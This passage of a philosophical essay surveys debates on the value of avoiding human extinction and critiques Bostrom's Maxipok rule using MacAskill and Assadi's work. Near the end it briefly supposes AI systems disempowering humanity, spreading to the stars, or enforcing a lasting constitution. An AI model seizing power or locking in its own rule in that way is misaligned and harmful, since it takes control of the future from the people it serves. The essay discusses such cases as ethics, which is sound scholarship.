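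In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that interests include benefits as well as burdens. Following Parfit's last work, they hold that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. If we don't create someone who would have been glad to live, we have failed to do something that would have been good for them. An obvious objection is that almost everything we do prevents somebody from being born, so almost everything we do would be wrong. They answer that possible people's claims on us need not be as strong as those of people who exist. This avoids that conclusion but leaves open how much weight trillions of weaker claims would have together.

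Many people who reject the total view hold the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have strong reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. This may seem to make humanity's survival bad, because some future people will be miserable, which counts against having descendants, while the happiness of the rest does not count in favor of it.

Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose we could add two people to the world, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. On the asymmetry, adding them makes the world neither better nor worse. Now suppose one would instead have −1 and the other 5. This is plausibly an improvement, since one gains more than the other loses. If adding nobody were better than this improved outcome, it would also be better than adding both people at 1, which contradicts the asymmetry. So adding a miserable person alongside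 a happy one need not make the world worse.

By similar reasoning, someone who accepts the asymmetry may also be unable to show that survival is better than extinction, even if survival would bring other benefits. This is because the neutral value of extra lives can cancel out good things as well as bad ones.

### When suffering comes first

Negative utilitarians judge outcomes by how much suffering they contain, and hold that happiness cannot make up for it. The idea comes from a remark by Karl Popper, who later disowned this reading of it. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that anyone who held the view should welcome a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly, because everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived. Mogensen points out that Smart's argument is incomplete, since animals would go on suffering after we were gone. But in a billion years or two the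 brightening sun will boil the oceans and end animal suffering on Earth, whereas people, if they survived, might by then have spread suffering to other worlds.

Few philosophers now accept negative utilitarianism, and those who accept it as a way of ranking outcomes can still think killing is wrong. Many more people give suffering more weight than happiness. If a miserable life counts ten times as much as an equally intense happy one, survival is good only if fewer than one life in 11 is miserable.

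Views like these conflict with Maxipok even when a future goes well. Suppose Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people all live, and one in 10,000 lives in unrelieved misery while the rest flourish. Under Maxipok, this outcome is okay, but it contains a trillion miserable lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. A negative utilitarian would think it far worse than extinction, although someone who gave misery ten times the weight of happiness would think it excellent.

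### Discounting future welfare

Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. If the discount applies to welfare itself, a year of happy life is worth less merely because it comes later. In the table, every year of humanity's future is equally good before discounting, and one unit is the undiscounted value of one year.

| Annual discount rate | Value of a single year, 1,000 years from now | Value of the next 1,000 years | Value of the next billion years |
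|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.00005 | 100 | 100 |

If future welfare is discounted at 1 per cent a year, the next billion years are worth no more than a century at full value. Cutting the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point is then worth one year of humanity's welfare. It would be worth ten years at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent and ten million years with no discounting. One year of everyone's welfare is still a great deal, but it no longer outweighs everything else a government could do. In Parfit's case, where the loss begins only after a thousand years, the entire lost future is worth less than two days of humanity's welfare at the 1 per cent rate.

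The same rate makes one death today as bad as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years, which is hard to believe if the victims would suffer just as much. A better reason to discount is that the future may not happen. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, or 9.5 per cent over a century. This kind of discounting is no reason to neglect the risk, because people can lower the rate by making extinction less likely. Permanently halving the annual risk to 0.05 per cent would double the expected length of the future from about 1,000 years to 2,000.

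A review of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books rejects discounting the value of later lives but warns that, without discounting, we could become "moral slaves" to the future. We can avoid this without discounting because, as Mogensen explains in *Staking Our Future*, the act with the best prospects need not be obligatory. We may believe that it would violate people's rights or require more sacrifice than morality can demand. A government could then accept Bostrom's figures and still refuse to imprison innocent people or impoverish its citizens to make the future slightly safer.

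### Lenman and the timing of extinction

James Lenman argues that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, at least if it isn't too soon, because some generation will have to be the last. He thinks we have reason to hope that it isn't ours or our grandchildren's, but that from an impartial point of view, being the last would be no worse for us or them than for people a million years from now.

Lenman rejects the argument that a later extinction is better because it lets more people live. He compares humanity to the white rhino. Few of us think the world would be better simply for having more white rhinos at once, so he asks why it would be better to have more of them over time. Similarly, he argues, if we don't want as many people as possible alive today, we have no more reason to want as many generations as possible.

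One reply is to accept the comparison between extra generations and extra planets. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined God choosing between a universe with one happy planet and a universe with two. He felt strongly that two would be better, and thought the same of extra generations. His view is consistent, but it appeals only to people who already believe that adding happy people makes the world better.

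Kavka and others also suggested that early extinction is like dying young, because it cuts a story short. Lenman denies that human history has a natural shape the way a human life does. In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Frick (2014) agrees with him on this point, arguing that humanity has no projects beyond those of its members and can't itself lose anything by ending.

Frick's own reply, developed further in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Lenman assumes that we respond to something valuable by wanting as much of it as possible. But people who value an endangered language want it to survive without necessarily wanting everyone to speak it or regretting that nobody spoke it in the age of the dinosaurs. Similarly, you may dread being dead in five years without minding that you did not exist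 five years before your birth.

On Frick's view, the survival of the biological species isn't enough. He imagines people who lay eggs and vanish without trace before their young hatch, so that each generation knows nothing of earlier ones. Their species would survive without much of what makes humanity valuable. He also allows that the reason to preserve humanity could be overridden if future lives would not be worth living.

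Frick can therefore agree with Parfit, without counting the unborn, that a war that kills everyone is much worse than one that kills 99 per cent of people. But he calls the reason to preserve humanity weighty without quantifying it, so we can't use his argument to work out how many people we should let die today to make humanity's survival slightly more likely. Some people doubt that humanity deserves to be cherished. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be "a special tragedy". Mogensen adds that anyone who wants to conserve valuable things should also mourn the species and ecosystems that people are destroying.

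### Heirs and ancestors

Other philosophers look for reasons in what we already care about. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what gives our lives meaning depends on other people living after us. A researcher looking for a cancer cure that is decades away would have little reason to continue if humanity were about to end, and nobody could pass on a tradition. We also love humanity and want the things we value to last.

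Frick accepts these reasons but expects most of them to fade within a few generations. They don't easily explain why we should look for asteroids that might hit the Earth in thousands of years. Jonathan Glover's thought experiment raises a similar doubt. He imagines a drug that would make everyone alive infertile but so happy that they would not mind being the last generation. Glover thinks it would still be wrong to let humanity end this way, even though the people alive would lose nothing on balance.

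Robert Adams bases his concern for the human future on loyalty to it as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". The project includes the search for knowledge, the arts, our hopes for our grandchildren, and the attempt to build a more just and peaceful society. Bostrom infers that Adams has a strong reason to oppose existential catastrophe, which would end the project or drastically limit it.

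That seems right, but loyalty to this project wouldn't always lead to the same choices as Maxipok. Adams cares about continuity with the human past, so he could regret a future in which wise and happy successors had forgotten us, even if it achieved everything Bostrom hopes for. And since justice is part of the project, a person who spends her life fighting corruption is already serving it, and she doesn't have to think that preventing extinction should come first.

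Bostrom also suggests that we may have a duty to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. Someone who inherits a family farm may feel such a duty strongly, but the duty wouldn't be a million times stronger if the farm could last a million times longer. It gives us a reason to avoid being the generation that loses everything, regardless of how many people the universe could hold.

### Extinction and tyranny

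Maxipok combines two aims that these views often separate: preventing the loss of people who would otherwise have lived, and preventing terrible lives for people who will live. Greaves notes that people who reject the first aim may still accept the second. The table compares Parfit's childless generation with a permanent tyranny under which most people are miserable.

| View | Everyone lives long, but has no children | Permanent, miserable tyranny | Does avoiding both come first? |
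|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Immense loss, if later lives would be good | Even worse | Usually, if we can reduce the risk enough |
| Person-affecting | Little or no loss | Terrible for its subjects | Depends on the danger to particular people |
| Negative utilitarian | Probably a gain | Far worse than extinction | Only avoiding tyranny could |
| Discounting at 1% | Almost no loss | Terrible, mostly for its early subjects | Only if the danger is near and cheap to reduce |
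| Frick | Loss of something valuable in itself | Terrible, though humanity survives | Not always |

This disagreement is hard to see when policy has the single target of reducing the total risk of existential catastrophe. Suppose one policy leaves a 3 per cent risk of extinction and a 1 per cent risk of miserable tyranny, while another leaves risks of 1 and 2 per cent. Under maxipok, the second policy is better because the total risk is 3 per cent instead of 4. A negative utilitarian would choose the first because its risk of tyranny is half as large.

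On a strict person-affecting view, even a global tyranny is harder to condemn if its subjects' lives are poor but worth living. The regime would affect who met whom, so most people born under it would never have existed without it, and it would not have made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He proposed that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whoever they are. This principle counts against the tyranny, but also against extinction, which would not benefit future people at all.

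Frick tries to avoid this result while still condemning the tyranny. He thinks our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existing. Similarly, we have a reason to keep a promise if we make it, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. If people are going to live, we should choose a world in which they live well.

The total view has a different difficulty. In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia. A thousand billion people with a welfare of 1 have twice the total welfare of ten billion people with a welfare of 50. A total utilitarian would have to prefer the larger society, even if it was a tyranny.

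### Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty

Bostrom's principle is that we have some reason to prevent what might be bad and would not be good. It also applies when we don't know which moral view is right. For example, a person undecided between the total view and Lenman's has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would be terrible on the total view, while its timing doesn't matter on Lenman's. Bostrom adds that if we survive, we may find out which view is right.

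The simple version of this argument fails if we think there is some chance that extinction would be good, as a negative utilitarian might. We then have to weigh the views against each other, perhaps by multiplying what is at stake on each view by our confidence in it. If we give the total view a 10 per cent chance of being right and think extinction would mean losing 10¹⁶ lives on that view, the expected loss is 10¹⁵ lives, far more than the eight billion deaths that matter on a person-affecting view. But with this method, whichever view has the largest numbers largely determines the answer. Even a small chance that a trillion miserable lives outweigh any amount of happiness could make survival look worse than extinction.

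This method can also make us more pessimistic about survival in less extreme cases. Some philosophers think that adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare is above a positive "critical level". Mogensen explains that someone who thinks this view and the total view are equally likely should generally act as if the critical level were half as high. If the critical level is 4, for instance, they would treat it as 2, so adding people with a welfare of 1 would count as making the world worse, even though those people's lives are worth living.

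MacAskill and his co-authors suggest rescaling theories that have no common unit, so that each has influence in proportion to our confidence in it. In a choice between two options, this works like a weighted vote. Suppose we are 30 per cent confident in the total view, 50 per cent in a person-affecting view and 20 per cent in negative utilitarianism. A free programme to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone might win by 80 to 20, because saving people who already exist matters on the person-affecting view too. If the programme instead used money that could cure a common and painful disease, and the risk of extinction was small, it might lose by 70 to 30, with only the total view in favour.

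Bostrom accepts that the priority of reducing existential risk "may vary substantially among different moral theories". A vote among these theories may be the wrong way to settle the disagreement, because the total view and the person-affecting view both measure welfare and so may share a unit. If they do, the total view's far larger numbers would outweigh the person-affecting view's, and someone only 30 per cent confident in the total view would have to act almost as if it were certain.

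## Treating all okay futures as equally good

Someone who fully accepts the total view, and so has no moral disagreement with Bostrom, can still reject Maxipok because it gives no weight to making an okay future better. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi make this objection in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026). They write for people who already accept strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They argue that a decision can affect the far future in two ways, and that Maxipok accounts for only one.

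### Existential impact and trajectory impact

An action can make an okay outcome more likely, or it can make okay outcomes better. To separate these effects, *Beyond Existential Risk* compares an action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money under their control. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *Px* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do *x*.
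- *Pb* is the probability of avoiding it under the baseline.
- *Kx* is the expected value of the future if we do *x* and avoid catastrophe.
- *Kb* is the expected value of the future if we follow the baseline and avoid catastrophe.

If a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of doing *x* is *Px* × *Kx*, and the gain over the baseline is:

*PxKx* − *PbKb* = (*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*)

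The existential impact of *x* is (*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb*, the part of the gain that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The trajectory impact is *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*), the part that comes from changing how good the future is if we avoid catastrophe. It includes *Px* because improving that future adds value only if we avoid catastrophe.

Suppose the baseline gives an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 100. One programme raises the chance to 82 per cent and the value to 105. Its existential impact is 2 and its trajectory impact is 4.1, for a total gain of 6.1 in expected value. A second programme raises the chance to 83 per cent and leaves the value at 100, for a gain of 3. Someone following maxipok would choose the second programme, although it does less than half as much good.

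This split sets the value of every catastrophe at 0, so it leaves out the benefit of making one less bad, such as by making a permanent tyranny less cruel.

### The strong world government

In MacAskill and Assadi's main example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to unite under a strong world government. Uniting would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to 0. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

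| Choice | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Strong world government | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Forming the government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. Maxipok still recommends it, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe at any threshold Greaves suggests. MacAskill and Assadi call this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse" in *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of their essay.

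The example proves that reducing existential risk can do more harm than good, even for someone who cares only about the long-term future. It doesn't show how often real choices are like this, or that a world government would be a bad idea. With the same 5 per cent loss, governments should unite if the risk of extinction is above 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, for instance, uniting gives an expected value of 0.95 and staying apart gives 0.90. The figures are invented, and a real government would find the 5 per cent loss much harder to estimate than the table suggests.

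### When ignoring the difference is harmless

Maxipok would do little harm if all okay futures were about equally good. They would be under an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, that the possible values of the future fall into two tight clusters, one near zero and one very high, with little probability in between. Nothing we did would then move the future outside these clusters, so the only useful thing we could do is make the high one more likely.

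Bostrom accepted that his approach works best under roughly these conditions. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead sent him a draft criticising the rule, and *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) prints Bostrom's emailed reply in full. He wrote that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many equally plausible futures vary continuously in quality, he said, it becomes "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices", and we would need a more complicated calculation.

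To test the rule, *Beyond Existential Risk* restates it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact would achieve at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact. The claim is false if some of the best available actions do little to prevent catastrophe.

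Dichotomy supports this claim only if we can also change the risk of catastrophe by a meaningful amount. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which MacAskill and Assadi consider fairly innocuous. Suppose every okay future is worth between 98 and 100, and we have an 80 per cent chance of reaching one. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would add 1.6 to the expected value, as much as cutting the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. If we could cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, the small differences among okay futures might matter more. Bostrom's most famous calculation concerns a cut of a millionth of a percentage point. But someone who can change the risk by so little can probably change the quality of the future by very little too.

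Dichotomy looks implausible at first. A world under a permanent dictator, for example, could have almost any value, because he could use his power to do good, harm or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi still consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

### Would survivors converge on a near-best society?

In his email to Beckstead, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* interprets this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90 per cent. The essay compares this to gravity, which pulls an object that passes close enough to a planet into orbit or onto the surface, while an object that stays far enough away escapes.

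Growing wealth might pull people towards the good, because most of us soon have enough of the things we want for ourselves, while someone who wants to relieve suffering can always use more money. In the essay's formula, a person's utility is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral aims. Extra spending on themselves adds less and less satisfaction, while extra spending on moral aims keeps adding about the same amount.

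Suppose a person values spending *x* on themselves at *f*(*x*) = ln *x* and spending *y* on moral aims at *g*(*y*) = *y*/1,000, and maximises the sum. This person cares very little about morality. With a budget of 1,000 or less, they spend everything on themselves. But they never want to spend more than 1,000 that way, so with a budget of a million they give 99.9 per cent to moral aims. If our descendants are immensely rich, they might likewise devote most of their resources to doing good, even if they care about it only weakly.

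MacAskill and Assadi doubt that those resources would go to the right things. Some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect as many galaxies as possible. The desire to be the richest person alive can be satisfied, but if many people have it, they will compete without limit. Moral aims can also be mistaken, so a rich civilisation might fill the universe with temples to a god who does not exist.

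People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, might still come to agree as they share evidence and arguments. This is the best hope for convergence, but it depends on people having that desire at the start. Someone devoted to one god or one nation, whatever the arguments, has no reason to move towards anyone else's view. And as the dictator example shows, a ruler can learn what is good without caring about it.

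Dichotomy would also hold if every surviving civilisation converged on the same mediocre society, perhaps through cultural evolution. But a dictator without rivals would face little evolutionary pressure, and a civilisation that understood such pressures could agree to resist them. Convergence is possible, but nobody has given a strong reason to expect it from almost every surviving civilisation.

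### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Dichotomy might also hold if a near-best future is easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are very happy, free and at peace, in a world with a restored natural environment and little animal suffering. Most of us would not trade this future for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. If that preference is right, the utopia has a large part of the value of the best possible future.

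One possible explanation is that value has an upper limit. On a bounded version of total utilitarianism, we add up everyone's wellbeing and then apply a function that rises ever more slowly towards a maximum. The table uses one such function, the hyperbolic tangent, and measures total wellbeing in an arbitrary unit.

| Total wellbeing | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
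| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

If the common-sense utopia has a total of 3, a civilisation that filled the universe would be less than half a per cent better, so nearly all flourishing futures would be about equally good. An upper limit on value also avoids fanaticism, because no outcome is good enough to justify a bet at extremely long odds.

The limit has to be in a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, most okay futures fall far short of it. If it is so low that humanity has almost reached it already, surviving adds little value.

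A second difficulty is that the value of what we do depends on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere. If distant aliens already enjoy a great deal, anything we add counts for less, because the curve is flatter there. It seems absurd that we should need to know about aliens, or about the happiness of ancient Egyptians, to decide what to do today. The differences among our possible futures also reappear in that case, which is a worse problem for Dichotomy. If the aliens' wellbeing comes to 3 and humanity can add either 0.001 or 0.01, both additions are tiny compared with the maximum, but the second is still worth about 9.9 times as much as the first. When we can make only a small difference to the total, a bounded view ranks our choices much as an unbounded one does.

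Terrible futures raise a further problem, because badness may have no limit even if goodness does. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia" that uses all the resources of the solar system to keep a huge number of beings in agony. A future with ten times as many tortured beings seems about ten times as bad, however bad the first one was. If so, we should accept a gamble between the larger hell and a painless end to civilisation, instead of the smaller hell for certain, only if the chance of the painless end is more than 90 per cent. (The essay prints this condition with the two probabilities swapped.)

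This would undermine Dichotomy, because bad futures would vary enormously in value instead of clustering near zero. It could also give us reason to promote extinction, contrary to Maxipok. By the essay's estimate, humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If the common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future, a universe full of torture could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that outcome would then outweigh all the good we could hope for.

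A defender could also limit how bad a future can be, and anyone who limited goodness to avoid fanaticism has a reason to do so. But if the two limits are equally far from zero, futures might cluster at the upper limit, zero and the lower limit. Turning the worst future into a near-best one would then be worth twice as much as preventing extinction, but Maxipok would count the two as equal.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

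A defender of Dichotomy could accept that futures vary widely but argue that only a few of them are worth much. If the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than any other likely use, futures without it are worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothesis Extremity of the Best. They use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule.

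*Beyond Existential Risk* counts the hypothesis as true if near-optimal uses of resources produce, on average, more than a thousand times as much value as the other good uses that future people might plausibly choose. The restriction to plausible choices matters because almost every possible arrangement of atoms is worthless, but that tells us little about what people will make. General Motors, for example, reliably produces working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of metal is one.

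Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from reports of extreme happiness. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Taken literally, and counting a few seconds as three, his claim would make that bliss about 100 million times as good as ordinary experience. In a survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense, more than half said the first was at least twice as intense.

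Research on perception suggests the opposite. As a light gets brighter or a weight heavier, our sensation of it grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical quantity, so each doubling adds about the same amount of sensation. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern. Both findings could be true, because pleasures of one kind might level off while some kinds remain far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but both may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

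Our choices about gambles also count against the hypothesis. Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, guaranteed, or a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience possible and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten neutral years. If the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than your best moments, the gamble has the higher expected value. MacAskill and Assadi think the guaranteed option is better, or at least not clearly worse. They admit that this judgement may only show a lack of imagination. We did not evolve to be happy, so other minds might be capable of much greater joy.

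They remain agnostic, which seems right. A few writers' memories and some experiments on human perception provide little evidence about the best experiences that any mind could have. If something other than pleasure is good for its own sake, we have even less evidence. For example, nobody knows how to measure whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

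### Divided futures

Even if valorium is vastly better than everything else, the future might contain any amount of it. Different groups may control different parts of space, and if only some of them want to produce valorium, the future's value would depend on how much each group controls. Individuals may also divide their resources between doing good and pleasing themselves.

For example, suppose a future devoted entirely to valorium is worth 100 and one without any is worth 0.1. The future is then worth about 10 if groups that produce valorium control 10 per cent of all resources, and about 11 if they control 11 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, this small shift adds about 0.9 to the expected value, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds only about 0.1. Someone following maxipok would ignore the shift, even though it does about nine times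 as much good.

This argument is strongest when a few large groups divide the universe. If there are thousands of independent groups, their differences may average out. Suppose each group has a 10 per cent chance of choosing valorium. With ten groups, the share of resources devoted to it could easily be 0 or 20 per cent. With 10,000 groups, it would almost certainly be between 9 and 11 per cent, so nearly every surviving future would be about equally good. That would make Dichotomy more plausible. But the groups might not be independent, since they could all inherit their values from the same AI system or the same early treaty. Improving that source would then improve the whole future.

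### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

We are uncertain whether societies converge, whether value has a limit and whether the best uses of resources are extremely good. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose we give a 50 per cent chance to Dichotomy, the view that every future is worth either about 0 or about 100, and a 50 per cent chance to the view that all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely. We should then think there is a 30 per cent chance that the future will be worth between 20 and 80.

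This conclusion might not follow if the stakes were much higher when Dichotomy is true, because that possibility could then dominate the calculation, as the time of perils does in Yetter-Chappell's. Whether the stakes are higher depends on how we compare theories of value that have no common unit. We could assume that the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same under every theory, or that something ordinary, such as stubbing a toe, is equally bad under every theory. If we use the stubbed toe, the best futures are far better under Extremity of the Best than under its rivals.

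But the same method gives more weight to more extreme versions of the hypothesis. If we give a 10 per cent chance to valorium being 1,000 times better than the alternatives, that version adds 100 to the average. We could hardly give less than a 1 per cent chance to its being 100,000 times better, which adds 1,000. A 0.1 per cent chance of its being ten million times better adds 10,000. The sum keeps growing as we consider more extreme versions, so we would end up basing our decisions on the most extreme theory we could think of.

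### If everything else washes out

Another defence of Maxipok does not need Dichotomy. Perhaps only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, and the effects of everything else, including wars and changes in values, will fade over millions of years. If so, efforts to improve an okay future would make no difference in the long run.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that if even a worldwide dictatorship eventually fades, preventing one doesn't protect the long-term future. The only permanent loss would be the end of civilisation. Someone who believes that nothing else has a permanent effect should therefore follow a narrower rule, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Max-PS: maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

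The two rules differ most over AI. A hostile AI that killed everyone would still count as human-originating civilisation, so Max-PS gives no reason to work on making AI share our aims. Ord, however, ranks this work above every other way of reducing existential risk. MacAskill goes further in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, the human species continues, and that in essentially all of them AI still spreads to the stars. He sees AI safety as a matter of who guides the long-term future rather than whether there is one.

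The methods of lock-in described earlier could make moderate changes last as long as terrible ones, so Maxipok can't be defended by saying that only terrible changes last. An AI that could enforce a cruel constitution for a million years could also enforce a mediocre one, and a border between star systems could last just as long whether the neighbours were brutal or slightly selfish. So if we worry about permanent tyranny, we should also expect some smaller differences to be permanent.

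### Replies on behalf of a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the idea of existential hope with Ord, objects in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* to MacAskill and Assadi asking whether Maxipok is false. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a heuristic, and no heuristic is right every time. Cotton-Barratt thinks we should judge it by how often it guides people well compared with the other heuristics they might have used.

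This makes an example like the strong world government much less damaging to Maxipok. A navigator who always steers away from rocks will sometimes take a longer route, but that is no reason to stop avoiding rocks. Cotton-Barratt says that before giving up Maxipok he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, not just proof that they exist. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi argue fairly well against a very strong version of the rule, but recommend their own priorities without showing that people who pursued them would do better.

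He seems right that nobody has shown this. Ignoring trajectory impact can be the best policy, even when that impact is large, if our estimates of it are mostly noise. But we also have no record of how well following Maxipok works, because nobody can check a decision against its effects a million years later. A reader who commented on MacAskill and Assadi's summary argued that the rule assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, when we don't know whether slowing AI development would make us safer. If that is true, Maxipok loses some of its practical advantage.

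Cotton-Barratt also suggests that Maxipok needs only a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most lock-ins that predictably take us away from the best futures leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value we would otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would already require us to prevent them. He accepts there could be exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

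A few exceptions would not matter much. If nine out of ten harmful lock-ins each destroyed 95 per cent of the future's value and the tenth destroyed half, preventing only the severe ones would still address about 94 per cent of the expected loss. The result changes if mild lock-ins are more common or easier to prevent. If there were ten mild ones for each severe one, the mild ones would cause 84 per cent of the loss. Cotton-Barratt says he finds the weaker claim intuitive, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it. The claim also concerns only harm. A future with no harmful lock-in might still achieve only a fifth of what it could, and the weaker claim is no reason to ignore ways of improving it.

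Another reply, from a participant in the forum discussion of the essay, is that rival governments can cooperate more easily to avoid extinction than to achieve an ideal future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should shape its future. If each tried to improve the future by its own standards, they might compete to seize control of it, which could increase the risk of catastrophe.

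This is a strong argument for a shared target of avoiding extinction and collapse. It is a weaker argument for Maxipok, which also treats permanently flawed futures as catastrophes, because rival governments disagree about which futures are flawed. Rivals may also be able to agree on some ways of improving the future. For example, a treaty that expires unless its members renew it gives every country, whatever its values, a chance to change the terms later.

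### What could replace Maxipok?

Beckstead had proposed a replacement in 2013. He was revising Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians should care more about the safety of technological development than about its speed. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of its value, so reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. Beckstead found this comparison plausible but noticed that it leaves out other lasting changes. To show that preventing catastrophe comes first, Bostrom would also have to compare prevention with those changes.

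Beckstead called them trajectory changes and distinguished them from merely making something happen sooner. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. But if other people had written the American constitution, the country might still have a different one today, because constitutions are hard to change. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, whereas *Past and future trajectory changes* reserves the term for improvements made in other ways and requires them to be "sticky". Beckstead concluded that we should make the path-dependent features of the far future, those that depend on what happens now, as good as possible.

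Bostrom replied that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be correct, until all that is left is "do what is best". He thought a philosopher could rest there, "having achieved perfect sterility". Beckstead's principle is not quite that empty, because following it means looking for lasting effects. But it gives less guidance than Maxipok, and Beckstead admitted that its practical implications were very uncertain.

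He suggested that it favours broad efforts such as better education, science and political institutions. Nobody could have predicted how Jesus's life would affect later centuries, and when we can't predict lasting effects in detail, it makes sense to improve the judgement of the people who will shape them. Bostrom answered that Maxipok doesn't favour narrow methods. Someone who follows it may decide that better schools reduce existential risk more than asteroid defences do.

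MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care about the long-term future should work on "grand challenges", which are events whose surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. The decision about a strong world government qualifies, since it changes the expected value by about 4 per cent. Preventing every natural existential catastrophe this century would not qualify if the risk is one in 10,000, as Ord estimates. Their own examples include the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space, and the institutions that are in place when AI overtakes human abilities.

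They suggest that governments could delay irreversible choices, for example by temporarily banning settlement beyond the Earth, or improve them by ensuring that no single country or company controls the most powerful AI. The 0.1 per cent threshold identifies important decisions but not which way to decide them. It also does not account for how much anyone can do. Beckstead noted in 2013 that one problem being bigger than another is only a weak reason to work on the bigger one first.

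In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill divides the task into survival and flourishing. Survival is the chance that we avoid an early catastrophe, and flourishing is how good the future is if we do. The future's expected value is roughly the product of the two. If we have a 90 per cent chance of survival but would then achieve only 30 per cent of the possible value, making survival certain would add 3 percentage points of that value, while perfect flourishing would add 63. Someone who is optimistic about survival might therefore focus on flourishing, although these figures don't measure how easy either gain would be.

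The division also avoids an ambiguity. In another forum comment, MacAskill complains that people easily confuse existential risk with extinction risk, and that the term "existential risk" fails to distinguish two quite different ways of affecting the future. For example, a permanent dictatorship is a failure to flourish, but Bostrom's term groups it with extinction.

MacAskill has since suggested aiming for viatopia, his term for a society well placed to steer itself towards an excellent future. He contrasts this with utopianism, which starts from a picture of the final destination, and protopianism, which means solving one pressing problem at a time. To work out what such a society would need, he borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things useful to people whatever their aims. Wisdom, security and the ability to cooperate would be natural candidates.

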